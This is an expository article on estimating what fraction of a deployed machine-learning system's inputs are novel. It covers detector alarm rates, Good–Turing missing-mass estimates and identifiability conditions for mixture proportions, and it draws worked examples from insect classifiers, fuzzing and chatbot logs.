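# Estimating what share of a deployed AI system's inputs lie outside its training data

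## What counts as an input outside the training data?

A machine-learning system learns from a fixed collection of examples, its training data, and then works on inputs that nobody selected for it. Many of these inputs resemble the training examples, but the system's test results are a poor guide to how it handles those that do not, because the test examples usually came from the same collection. Researchers study this problem as out-of-distribution detection, novelty detection or open-set recognition, and most of their work concerns how to tell whether a single input is unfamiliar. The people who run a system often need to know what fraction of all its inputs are unfamiliar. Statisticians call estimating this fraction mixture-proportion estimation, because it means working out how much of a mixed sample comes from one of its sources.

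Which inputs count as outside the training data depends on what "unfamiliar" means. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from ecology, a classifier that identifies insects in freshwater samples so that scientists can detect environmental change. When a sample contains a species that was absent from training, the classifier labels it as one of the species it was trained on, and the scientists draw wrong conclusions from the counts. The system in this example is BugID, presented in *Automated processing and identification of benthic invertebrate samples* (Lytle, Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues, 2010). It was trained to identify the larvae of nine stonefly taxa (named biological groups, such as species or genera) from streams in the Pacific Northwest.

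### Four meanings of "outside"

An input most plainly counts as outside the training data when its category was absent from training. BugID has no label for mayflies, so any name it gives one is wrong. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) lists three reasons why such inputs keep arriving. First, scientists have not described most species, including an estimated 86% of those on land. Second, many described species have no usable data; only 65% of the more than two million on the main checklist have a record in GBIF, the largest public pool of sightings. Third, builders often restrict a model to a regional list, which leaves out species that are well documented elsewhere.

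In a second sense, an input is outside the training data when it falls in a region with no training examples. An image can be represented as a point in a space whose axes are its measurements. Lytle and colleagues photographed their training specimens from above, so a stonefly of a known class lying belly up still has a correct label but falls in a part of the space with no training images. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) classifies such cases as covariate shift, a change in the inputs that doesn't change the correct labels, and reserves "semantic shift" for new classes.

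Whether an input lies in a region with "no data" depends on how the region's boundary is drawn. One precise boundary is the convex hull, the smallest shape that contains every training point and the straight line between any two points in the shape. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that in any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull, which would put the outside share near 100% for nearly every modern system. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) applied the same definition to the activity of a network's last hidden layer, where the network has already condensed its input, and found most test points inside. The share under this definition can therefore range from nearly all inputs to a minority, depending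 on the space in which the hull is drawn.

Third, an input may fall where training had little data. BugID's builders had about 100 specimens of most taxa but only 24 of *Moselia*, which had the lowest rate of correct identification, 89.9%. Such inputs don't necessarily look unusual to a detector. When Lytle and colleagues added a step that rejects unfamiliar images, it rejected 7.6% of the *Moselia* images, the lowest rate of the nine taxa. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a low-density input can come from the training distribution itself, so low density doesn't imply a distribution shift.

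Under the last meaning, an input is outside the training data if its exact combination of attributes, such as taxon, larval stage and stream, is missing from the training log, however close it is to a recorded combination. This definition suits data made of separate items, such as words or event codes, but adding an attribute can raise the share of combinations that count as new and never lower it.

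Suppose BugID processes 1,000 images from a stream that supplied none of its training images (the numbers are invented). Fifty show species outside the nine taxa. Thirty of those look much like *Calineuria*, a well-covered stonefly, and the other 20 look like nothing in the training set. Another 200 show known stoneflies lying belly up because the jet that turns specimens over misfired, and 40 are ordinary views of *Moselia*. The outside share is 5% if we count missing categories, 22% if we count empty regions (the 200 belly-up stoneflies plus the 20 unfamiliar specimens), and 4% if we count thin regions (the *Moselia* images). If the log records the stream, all 1,000 images count as new situations because the stream is new to BugID.

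In *Insect Identification in the Wild*, Jain, Cunha and colleagues (2024) gathered pictures from automatic insect cameras at 22 stations. Entomologists labelled 52,948 insects in them: 70% were not moths, 27% were moths and 3% were unidentifiable. The training photographs came from museums and members of the public, and showed only adults. A model that names moth species would have no category for at least 70% of the insects, and all of the pictures come from a kind of camera absent from its training data. The entomologists could identify the species of only 38% of the moths. For many of the others, nobody can tell from the picture whether the species was on the training list, so even under the simplest definition, an input whose category was missing from training, the share can't be counted exactly.

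### Two sources and two samples

The statistical methods sidestep this quarrel by treating the traffic as coming from two sources. One, the known distribution P0, produces familiar inputs. The other, the novel distribution P1, produces the rest. A deployment input comes from P1 with probability α and from P0 otherwise:

deployment distribution = (1 − α) · P0 + α · P1

α is the share of inputs that are novel, which is the quantity to be estimated. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) call this equation the contamination model in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, and Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues also use it.

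The operator has two samples. The reference sample contains inputs known to be familiar, drawn from P0. For BugID, these would be verified pictures of the nine stoneflies. The deployment sample contains unlabelled inputs from real use, drawn from the mixture. The share is hard to estimate because nobody has a sample from P1.

Choosing among the four meanings then amounts to choosing a reference sample. Belly-up stoneflies count towards α unless the operator includes them in that sample. The thin-region meaning mostly no longer applies, because a *Moselia* larva that turns up at its usual rate belongs to P0 however few specimens the builders had.

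Under this model, novel inputs need not look odd. Chen and colleagues found that detectors had more trouble with unseen moths from neighbouring areas than with moths from Australia, probably because the neighbours are more closely related to the species in training. The traditional approach to novelty detection flags inputs where familiar ones are sparse. Blanchard and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that novel inputs are spread evenly over the region that familiar ones occupy. A single new species that resembles *Calineuria* will pass such a test. But if many such images arrive, comparing the deployment sample with the reference sample will reveal more *Calineuria*-like images than expected, even though no single image can be identified as novel.

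Machine-learning researchers call the same arrangement PU learning, short for learning from positive and unlabelled examples. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, define it as training a two-way classifier with labelled examples of one class, the positives, plus an unlabelled pool that contains both classes. Here the positives are the familiar inputs, but Blanchard and colleagues treat familiar inputs as negatives, and papers on detection count a correctly flagged novelty as a "true positive". The meaning of π also varies. Wang and colleagues use it for the share of positives, which is 1 − α in the notation used here, whereas Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, use it for the share of negatives in the unlabelled pool, which is α.

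That literature distinguishes two ways of collecting the samples. In what Wang and colleagues call the two-sample setting, the reference and deployment samples are drawn independently. In the one-sample setting, an operator labels some of the familiar inputs in a single pool and removes them to use as the reference sample, which raises the share of novel inputs in what remains. If 500 of 10,000 inputs are novel, moving half of the 9,500 familiar ones into the reference sample leaves 5,250 inputs, including all 500 novel ones. The novel share rises from 5% to about 9.5%, and the operator has to correct for this increase to estimate the share in the original traffic.

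### Flagging an input and estimating a share

Most detectors give each input an anomaly score, which is higher for inputs that look less familiar. The operator picks an alarm threshold, and the system flags every input whose score exceeds it. Recall is the fraction of novel inputs that the system flags, and the false alarm rate is the fraction of familiar inputs that it flags.

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues note that the scores of novel and familiar inputs usually overlap, so a threshold rarely separates the two groups completely. Part of the reason is what the scores measure. Li and colleagues argue that common scores measure either how unsure a classifier is about its label or how far an input lies from the training examples in the classifier's internal features, and neither is the same as whether the input came from another source. In one demonstration, they trained a network on airplanes,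 cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn the features that tell dogs from cats. When they then showed it dogs, a standard distance score achieved an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a random novel input outscores a random familiar one, so a coin toss would achieve 0.5.

Take a much better detector, with 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, and give it 10,000 inputs of which 5% are novel.

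| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Novel inputs | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Familiar inputs | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| All inputs | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

The detector raises 1,400 alarms, and 450 of them, about a third, are real. An operator who read the alarm rate as the novel share would report 14%, nearly three times the true 5%. The error arises because familiar inputs are so much more common that the 10% of them flagged by mistake outnumber the novel inputs caught, 950 to 450. Counting alarms overstates the share whenever false alarms outnumber misses, which for this detector means whenever fewer than half of the inputs are novel. Even with no novel inputs, it would flag 10% of the traffic.

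BugID rejected a larger share of images than was actually novel. At the threshold that Lytle and colleagues report, it rejected 757 of 3,826 images of known stoneflies and 807 of 1,047 test images of other invertebrates (349 pictures, each tested three times). It therefore rejected 32% of all the images, though only 21% were novel. The gap grows when novel images are rarer. The best detector compared in *CUBE*, by Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), was their own, and it raised false alarms on about 16% of familiar images when set to catch 95% of the images of unknown species from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. The Open-Insect collection has 197 such images and 18,163 test images of known Central American moths. If these were mixed together, the detector would flag roughly 187 of the novel images and 2,900 of the familiar ones, an alarm rate of 17% where the novel share is 1.1%.

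Better arithmetic can repair the count without improving a single alarm. Write r for recall, f for the false alarm rate and a for the fraction of inputs flagged. Then

a = α · r + (1 − α) · f, and so α = (a − f) / (r − f).

With the numbers in the table, (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) gives 0.05, the correct share, though the operator still doesn't know which 450 of the 1,400 flagged inputs are novel. The operator can measure f by running the detector on spare reference inputs, but measuring the recall, r, requires labelled novel inputs. Estimators that don't need such labels compare the two samples directly, and they identify α only if P1 meets certain conditions.

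A system can also rank inputs well without anyone knowing α, the share of inputs that are novel. Let h0 and h1 be the densities of familiar and novel inputs at a given point in the input space. The ideal ranking sorts inputs by h1/h0, which nobody can compute without examples of novel inputs. Blanchard and colleagues observe that the density of deployment inputs divided by h0 equals (1 − α) + α · h1/h0. This ratio increases with h1/h0 for any α above zero, so a classifier that learns to distinguish the reference sample from the deployment sample learns the right order. The operator still does not know how far down the ranking the novel inputs extend.

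### What an operator does with the number

Operators can use α to decide whether more training data is worth the cost. If 5% of stream images show unknown taxa, an expert who labels 2,000 random images will find about 100 of them, perhaps enough to add a taxon or two. At 0.1%, the expert would find only about two such images. Lytle and colleagues expected operators to send rejected specimens to a taxonomist and add new taxa to the training set over time.

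A high share may instead be a reason to restrict use. BugID's builders describe two settings where every specimen should belong to a known taxon: experiments with a controlled pool of species, and samples from which technicians have already removed everything else. An operator who finds a large α in raw field samples could use the system only in those two settings.

The share of novel inputs, α, also affects where to set the alarm threshold. Liu and colleagues use α, or an upper bound on it, to choose a threshold that guarantees catching a given fraction of novel inputs. Even without that guarantee, α determines how much of the reviewers' time goes on false alarms. At a novel share of 0.5%, the detector in the table would raise 1,040 alarms per 10,000 inputs, of which 45 would be real. Because few taxonomists are available to check new species, Chen and colleagues fix the false alarm rate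 at 5% and accept whatever recall results. Lytle and colleagues let the user choose the threshold. Their strictest setting removed 89.8% of the unknown invertebrates but also 38.9% of the stonefly images. They considered this trade-off most worthwhile when a sample contains many unknown taxa or poor specimens.

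## What can the training data alone say about unseen inputs?

An operator can estimate one kind of novelty before collecting any deployment inputs. Suppose every input belongs to a type, such as a taxon or a combination of taxon, larval stage and stream, and the training data is a log of n inputs drawn independently from one source. The missing mass is the probability that the next input from that source belongs to a type that isn't in the log. The operator can roughly estimate this probability from the number of types that appear exactly once in the log.

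### Counting the types seen once

The usual estimate of the missing mass, called the Good–Turing estimate, is f1/n, where f1 is the number of singletons, or types that appear exactly once in the log. Alan Turing developed it while working on the Enigma code during the Second World War, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Turing had a simple demonstration of why it works, but Good forgot the details and had to publish a different justification.

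Leaving out one input at a time is one way to see why f1/n works. Suppose a technician identifies 20 larvae from a stream (the numbers are invented): eight *Calineuria*, five mayflies of one species, three *Moselia*, two caddisflies of one species, one beetle and one dragonfly. The technician sets each larva aside in turn and checks whether its type is among the other 19. It is for every larva except the beetle and the dragonfly. So 2 of the 20 larvae, or 10%, would each have been a new type if collected last, and this fraction is f1/n.

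The same argument works for any log. Because the inputs are independent draws from one source, each was equally likely to come last. The last input is new if its type doesn't appear among the other n − 1, which makes it a singleton in the full log. So, on average, f1/n equals the missing mass after n − 1 inputs. One more input can only add to the recorded types, so on average f1/n slightly overestimates the missing mass after n inputs. The excess is at most 1/n, which matters only in tiny logs, such as a log with a single input, where the estimate is always 100%.

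### How close the estimate comes

A single log can mislead by chance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, restate a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz (2003) that limits this error. Write M for the missing mass and GT for f1/n. Then, with probability at least 1 − γ,

|M − GT| ≤ 1/n + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ) / n).

The first term allows for the small upward bias, and the second for random variation in both M and GT from one log to the next. The guarantee holds no matter how many types exist or how unevenly the source produces them.

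For 95% confidence, γ is 0.05 and ln(4/γ) is 4.38. With n = 10,000, the bound is 0.051, or about 5 percentage points. If 200 of the 10,000 inputs are singletons, the estimate is 2%, and the guarantee puts the missing mass between 0% and about 7%. Narrowing the bound to one percentage point takes about 257,000 inputs. For the 20 larvae, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points, so the missing mass could be anything from 0% to 100%.

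Approximate intervals are much narrower. One that Chang and colleagues tested is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 · √(f1 + 2·f2) / n, where f2 is the number of types seen exactly twice. With 200 singletons and 100 types seen twice, that gives 2% plus or minus 0.4 points. For the 20 larvae, the interval runs from 0% to about 30%. The formula is a large-sample approximation, though it performed well in simulations where all types were equally likely. It fails when a log has no types seen once or twice, because the interval's width then shrinks to zero. An alternative for low counts, which they also tested, has an upper limit of about 3.7/n in that case, or 0.04% for 10,000 inputs.

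### Types with too few examples

A system may also do badly on types that appeared only a few times in training. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore add a support threshold, τ, and define blind-spot mass, B(τ), as the total probability of all types that appear fewer than τ times in the log. At τ = 1 this is the missing mass, and higher thresholds also include types with few examples.

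They use it to split a model's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) · accuracy on supported types + B · accuracy on blind types.

If B is 20%, and the model is right 95% of the time on supported types and 60% of the time on blind types, its overall accuracy is 88%. Pal and colleagues call this a ceiling that coverage imposes on accuracy, but the equation is a weighted average that would hold for any division of the inputs into two groups. Blind types lower the ceiling only if the model does badly on them, and a model can do well on a rare type that resembles a common one. If B were 95% and overall accuracy 90%, the model would have to be right on at least 89% of the blind inputs.

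Pal and colleagues applied the measure to movement sensors and hospital records. For the sensors, they used 1,674 five-second windows of their own from wrist-worn devices, covering 12 activities such as walking, climbing stairs and falling, and 1,533 windows from two people in the public dataset PAMAP2. For the hospital records, they used 275 admissions from a demonstration version of the MIMIC-IV database, with the first four digits of the main diagnosis code as the type. At a threshold of five, they report a blind-spot mass of 94.9% for both the wrist sensors and the hospital, and conclude that most real operating conditions are effectively unseen in training.

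The 94.9% figure for the hospital data means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis that appeared fewer than five times. The abstract describes the measure as a Good–Turing estimate, but Pal and colleagues computed their results with plug-in frequencies, which set each type's probability equal to its share of the log. A type that never appeared therefore has a probability of zero, so at τ = 1 the method returns a blind-spot mass of zero for every dataset, even one in which every type appears only once and the Good–Turing estimate is 100%.

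At τ = 5 the shortcut does little harm, as a proper Good–Turing calculation shows. Chang and colleagues give Turing's estimate for types seen exactly r times: their total probability is about (r + 1) times the number of types seen r + 1 times, divided by n. Adding this up for r = 0 to 4 gives

B(5) ≈ (f1 + 2·f2 + 3·f3 + 4·f4 + 5·f5) / n,

where f3, f4 and f5 count the types seen three, four and five times. The plug-in version is the same sum without the last term. Only 14 admissions had a diagnosis that appeared five or more times, and at most one diagnosis among them can have appeared exactly five times, because two would leave four admissions over. The corrected figure is therefore either 94.9% or 96.7%.

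The 95% figure still holds after the correction, but it comes from a small log spread over many diagnosis codes. A hospital with 275,000 admissions coded the same way would have a much lower blind-spot mass at the same threshold. The figure also includes more than unseen inputs, since a diagnosis with four recorded admissions counts as blind.

### The answer depends on what counts as a type

The wrist-sensor figure depends even more on how the types are defined. If each activity is one type, five of the 12 activities account for 829 of the 1,674 windows, with at least 122 in each, so the blind-spot mass at a threshold of five can't exceed 51%. Pal and colleagues reached 94.9% by dividing each activity by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, using finer steps than in the rest of their study. They take the match with the hospital figure as evidence that poor coverage is a general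 property of deployed systems, but the match is weak evidence because they chose how fine the steps were.

The same effect appears on PAMAP2. Activity alone gives 14 types, splitting by tilt gives 44, and splitting again by intensity gives 78. The blind-spot mass also rises, although the 1,533 windows are the same. Merging types can only lower the blind-spot mass, because merged types pool their counts. A single type for everything gives a missing mass of zero, while adding an exact timestamp to the description makes every input a singleton and gives an estimate of 100%.

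The PAMAP2 windows also break the assumption of independent draws. Each window starts 2.5 seconds after the previous one and lasts five seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their data and often fall into the same type. This makes singletons rarer than they would be among independent draws, so a Good–Turing estimate would probably be too low.

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, did a similar calculation on a company's purchasing records, again with plug-in frequencies, to test where an AI agent could safely take over. Adding details such as the transaction's value and whether a person or a system had acted increased the number of types from 42 to 668. They then counted the examples of each pair of a type and the next action. They report that 1.7% of decisions fell in pairs with fewer than 50 examples and 12.5% in pairs with fewer than 1,000. An operator chooses both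 the types and the threshold, and either choice can change the answer severalfold.

### Software testing, where the types are clear

Inputs divide into countable types more clearly in software testing. A fuzzer is a program that tests another program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. It records the path each input takes through the tested program's code. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treats these paths as species and the inputs as individual animals. If no input has caused a crash so far, an input that causes one must follow a new path. The missing mass, which is the probability that the next input follows a new path, is therefore an upper bound on the probability that the next input exposes a crash.

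In his main example, the fuzzer AFL tested an image-processing library, libjpeg-turbo.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated missing mass, f1/n | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The last two rows measure different things. After 12 hours, an estimated 22% of the paths were still missing, but only about seven inputs in a million would reach one of them. The number of missing types is also harder to estimate. Böhme used a formula from ecology that adds f1² / (2·f2) to the number of types already found. With the 12-hour counts, the formula gave a total of about 6,370 paths, but after a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 and the formula gave a total of 5,408. So the share found after 12 hours was probably closer to 91% than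 to 78%.

Böhme notes that the estimate applies only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. The library's developers could not use it to learn how often their users' images follow untested paths. Each discovery can also change what AFL generates next, because it favours variations on inputs that reached new code. In the 2018 experiments, Böhme found that the estimates still improved as testing went on. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates are systematically and substantially too low for fuzzers of this kind. An engineer who stopped testing when the estimate fell to an acceptable level might need to test for orders of magnitude longer before the true value fell that far.

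The estimate can also be too high when testers count blocks of code instead of whole paths, because one input can then touch many types at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate this with an imaginary program that has a long, rarely used branch. The 100th input enters that branch for the first time, and the number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Building on earlier work by Ma and Chao, they instead count the inputs that contain at least one singleton. There are three of these, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, the median error of this method was a fifth of the Good–Turing error. The same correction would suit any input with several attributes, such as a prompt with a language, a topic and a format.

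### Language models and their prompts

Several studies of language models apply the Good–Turing idea to what the models learn or produce. Kalai and colleagues use it to explain why models state falsehoods. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, they expect a model with only its initial training to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, because it can't work out an unseen birthday from the rest of the data. Their proof assumes that each fact has only one wording and that questions come from the same distribution as the training data. They call the second assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it doesn't hold.

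Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, ask a model the same question repeatedly and estimate the probability that the correct answer has yet to appear. Repeated sampling suits the method because every answer comes from the same model and prompt. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Forking*, took pairs of tokens (words or parts of words) that a model had seen in training and measured directly how often, in held-out text, the next token had never followed that pair in training. This share fell slowly as pairs became more common, roughly in proportion to the training count raised to the power −0.23. For a pair with ten times as many training examples, the share was only about 41% lower.

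Whole prompts are harder to sort into types, since people rarely type the same long request twice. *MeanCache* (2024) offers one possible rule, which treats two prompts as the same if their meanings are close enough. It examined more than 27,000 ChatGPT queries from 20 people and found that, on average, 31% of a person's queries were highly similar to one of that person's earlier queries. The other 69% would count as new under this rule, but a stricter similarity threshold would raise that share. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies f1/n to units sampled from language models and groups them by form. Paraphrases therefore count as separate types, which inflates the number of singletons, so the study treats its results as upper bounds on novelty.

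The source of real prompts also changes over time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses WildChat-4.8M, a collection of chatbot conversations, and excludes conversations after September 2024 from its main results because traffic that appeared automated rose sharply after that date. Templates, which it defines as openings of 500 characters shared by at least 100 conversations, account for 39% of the whole collection. An estimate from a log that ended in August 2024 would have described only the earlier traffic. The share of inputs counted as new also depends heavily on how types are defined. Nearly all the templated conversations are repeats if a type is defined by the opening alone, but each one with different details filled in is new if a type is defined by the whole text.

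Even a perfect estimate of the missing mass would not give the novel share, α. A rare stonefly absent from the log comes from the familiar source, P0, so it adds to the missing mass but not to α. If the system moves to a stream full of unknown species, α rises while f1/n stays the same, because the training log hasn't changed. The missing mass is useful as a baseline for the share of inputs that will be of unrecorded types when the source is unchanged. If the estimate from the log is 2% but 14% of deployment inputs are of unrecorded types, chance alone is an unlikely explanation in a large sample. The operator can estimate the second source's share only by comparing the deployment sample with the reference sample.

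## When does a deployment sample determine the novel share?

An operator with unlimited data would know exactly how often every kind of input occurs in the reference sample and in deployment, but might still be unable to determine the novel share, α, because nobody knows what the novel source, P1, produces. Some novel inputs may look exactly like familiar ones, and the two samples would be the same whichever source those inputs came from. The data does determine a minimum for α, but this minimum equals the true share only under conditions on P1 that the two samples can't confirm.

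### Why many shares fit the same data

Write P for the deployment distribution, so that P = (1 − α) · P0 + α · P1. Blanchard and colleagues prove that α isn't unique by moving some familiar mass into the novel component. Take an amount γ from the first term and add it to the second:

Suppose the deployment distribution is P = (1 − α) · P0 + α · P1, where P0 is the training distribution, P1 is the distribution of novel inputs, and α is the novel share. For any γ with 0 < γ ≤ 1 − α, the same distribution can also be written as P = (1 − α − γ) · P0 + (α + γ) · P1′, where P1′ = (α · P1 + γ · P0) / (α + γ). P is therefore consistent with a novel share of either α or α + γ, so a deployment sample of any size can't determine the share without an assumption about P1.

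The new component P1′ is a proper distribution because it is a mixture of two others, and P hasn't changed. Since γ can take any value from 0 to 1 − α, every novel share from α to 1 fits the data. When the share is 1, the novel source produces P by itself.

Some shares below α may fit as well. To test a candidate share s, subtract the familiar part from P and rescale the remainder:

Q(x) = (P(x) − (1 − s) · P0(x)) / s.

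Q always adds up to 1, so it can fail to be a distribution only by being negative somewhere. That happens if 1 − s exceeds P(x)/P0(x) at some input x that the familiar source produces. The smallest share that passes is therefore

α0 = 1 − the lowest value of P(x) / P0(x).

Blanchard and colleagues define the minimum novel share, α0, as the smallest proportion of novel inputs that can explain the difference between P0 and P. Every share from α0 to 1 fits the data, and no smaller share does. For continuous inputs, the "lowest" ratio may be a value that the ratio approaches but never reaches.

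The formula uses the lowest ratio because mixing in novel inputs dilutes the familiar ones by the same factor, 1 − α, everywhere, and novel inputs then raise the ratio wherever they fall. If some region contains familiar inputs but no novel ones, the ratio there is 1 − α, and α0 equals the true share.

### When the minimum is right and when it is half the truth

In this example, images come in four types, A to D, and the familiar source produces only A, B and C. The true novel share is 0.2. A "narrow" novel source produces only C and D, and a "broad" one produces all four types.

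| Type | P0 | Narrow P1 | Deployment | Ratio to P0 | Broad P1 | Deployment | Ratio to P0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| D | 0 | 0.75 | 0.15 | – | 0.50 | 0.10 | – |

With the narrow source, the lowest ratio is 0.8, so α0 is 0.2, which is correct. With the broad source, every ratio is 0.9, so α0 is 0.1, half the true share. Half of the broad source's images are of types A, B and C in the familiar proportions of 5 to 3 to 2, so they can't be distinguished from familiar images. Here are four of the explanations that fit the broad deployment data perfectly.

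| Candidate share | A | B | C | D |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Each row gives the novel distribution that its candidate share implies. The second row is correct, but having ten million images instead of a thousand would give an operator no more reason to pick it.

The size of the error follows from the same ratio. Let β be the lowest value of P1(x)/P0(x), which is also the largest fraction of P1 that could be a copy of P0. The lowest value of P/P0 is then (1 − α) + α · β, and subtracting it from 1 gives

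α0 = α · (1 − β).

For the broad source, β is 0.5. An estimator that converges to α0 will underestimate the novel share whenever β is above zero, and a larger sample won't correct this because it only brings the estimate closer to α0.

Overlap causes this error only if it extends to every part of the familiar inputs. If all the novel images were of type A, deployment would be 0.60 A, 0.24 B and 0.16 C. The lowest ratio would be 0.8, and α0 would be right even though no image would look new. The broad source produces many images of a type absent from the reference sample, yet its estimated share is half the true value. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends much more on whether some familiar inputs have no novel lookalikes than on how strange the novel inputs are.

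The choice of features also affects α0. Types A, B and C would merge if the operator's software recorded only whether an image looks like a known type. Under the narrow source, their combined ratio is 0.85, so α0 would drop from 0.2 to 0.15. Merging types can't reduce the lowest ratio, so coarser features can lower α0 but never raise it. An anomaly score also merges inputs, because it reduces each image to one number.

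### Three conditions, from strongest to weakest

*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) ranks the assumptions under which the data determines the share. The strongest is separability, which holds that the two sources have disjoint supports, meaning that no input could come from both. The problem then reduces to finding the inputs that the familiar source could not have produced. Separability fails if even one unseen stonefly can pass for *Calineuria*. It also fails with the narrow source, because both sources produce type C.

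A weaker condition requires only an anchor set, a region where familiar inputs sometimes fall and novel ones never do. Types A and B form one under the narrow source. An anchor set's deployment frequency divided by its reference frequency is 1 − α. Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, defend a similar condition using the example of handwritten digits. Different digits can look alike, but each has some examples that nobody could mistake for another digit.

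The anchor-set condition can fail when measurements have long tails. Suppose familiar larvae average 10 mm and novel ones 13 mm, and both lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 mm (the numbers are invented). Novel larvae can then have any length, so no range of lengths contains only familiar larvae. But almost all short larvae are familiar. The ratio P1/P0 is 0.22 at 11 mm, 0.011 at 10 mm and 0.00003 at 8 mm, and it approaches zero as length decreases further.

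The weakest condition, irreducibility, requires only that. P1 is irreducible if it isn't itself a mixture containing some P0, meaning that β is zero. If we rely on irreducibility alone, the useful evidence may lie far out in a tail. Only about 2% of the familiar larvae are shorter than 8 mm. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* that estimators can converge arbitrarily slowly under irreducibility. With an anchor set, the error of a suitable estimator shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), where n is the size of the smaller sample.

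Irreducibility fails if the novel lengths are more spread out. With a standard deviation of 2 mm for novel larvae, the ratio P1/P0 falls to a minimum of 0.11 at a length of 9 mm and then rises again. A true novel share of 20% would appear as 17.8%.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) describes three practical cases of this failure. In a radiation survey, the known source may be caesium-137 and the unknown source may be natural background radiation, which typically covers a wider range of energies and so overlaps the whole caesium spectrum. In marketing, the known group is past buyers, and no combination of traits such as age and income makes a purchase certain. In public health, the known group is people who reported a condition such as smoking, and some people with the same characteristics don't report it.

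In each case, no input is certain to be familiar, which Zhu and colleagues prove is equivalent to irreducibility failing. The highest probability that a deployment input is familiar is (1 − α) / (1 − α0), which equals 1 only when α0 is the true share. Under the broad source, it is 0.8/0.9, or 89%. Type A images make up 45% of deployment images, with 40 percentage points familiar and 5 novel.

How much a failure matters depends on what the lookalikes are. An operator of BugID, the stonefly classifier, might count every image from a new stream as novel, even though half of the insects there belong to the nine known taxa in their usual proportions. α0 would exclude that half, and it might be the more useful number, since BugID can already identify those insects. If the lookalikes are instead unknown species whose pictures happen to match the known ones, the samples are identical, but α0 excludes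 images that BugID will mislabel.

An operator may also want to let the known classes' proportions vary. Sanderson and Scott estimate each known class's share from a separate reference sample of that class and take the remainder as α. Irreducibility must then hold for every class against any mixture of the others, including the novel one. If A, B and C are separate classes under the narrow source, C fails this test because some novel images are of type C. The estimated class shares are 0.40, 0.24 and 0.21, which leaves 0.15 for α instead of 0.20.

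No test on the two samples can establish irreducibility. The samples reveal at most how much of P0 one could remove from P, whereas irreducibility concerns the novel distribution that remains once the true familiar share is removed (Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto, 2026, *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*). In the table of four explanations, all four rows produce the same data, but the novel source is irreducible only in the first. An operator without outside knowledge can still report α0 as a minimum, as long as the familiar inputs haven't changed.

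### Regrouping

Yao and colleagues proposed changing the problem so that it has an anchor set. Pick a small region and count the novel inputs inside it as familiar. The region then contains no novel inputs by definition, and the minimum novel share becomes

α · (1 − the fraction of novel inputs that fall in the region).

For the broad source, choosing type C as the region moves 10% of the novel inputs to the familiar side. The answer rises from 0.1 to 0.18, which is still too low but much closer to 0.2. The best region is one where P1/P0 is lowest. It contains a fraction β · P0(region) of the novel inputs, which is less than β unless the region covers everything the familiar source produces.

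To do this exactly, the operator would have to add only the region's novel inputs to the reference sample, in the right quantity, which requires knowing which inputs are novel and what α is. Yao and colleagues therefore approximate it. They train a classifier to tell the deployment sample from the reference sample, then copy the deployment inputs that look most like reference inputs into the reference sample. They copy a number equal to 10% of the deployment sample, a figure they chose after trials with two artificial datasets. Then they run an ordinary estimator.

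On nine real datasets, regrouping lowered the average error of all five estimators tested. The largest improvement was from 14.6 to 12.1 percentage points, and the smallest was from 11.7 to 11.1. On individual datasets, it lowered some errors and raised others. On the Shuttle dataset, for example, it cut one estimator's error by more than half at some sample sizes but raised another's at all three sample sizes.

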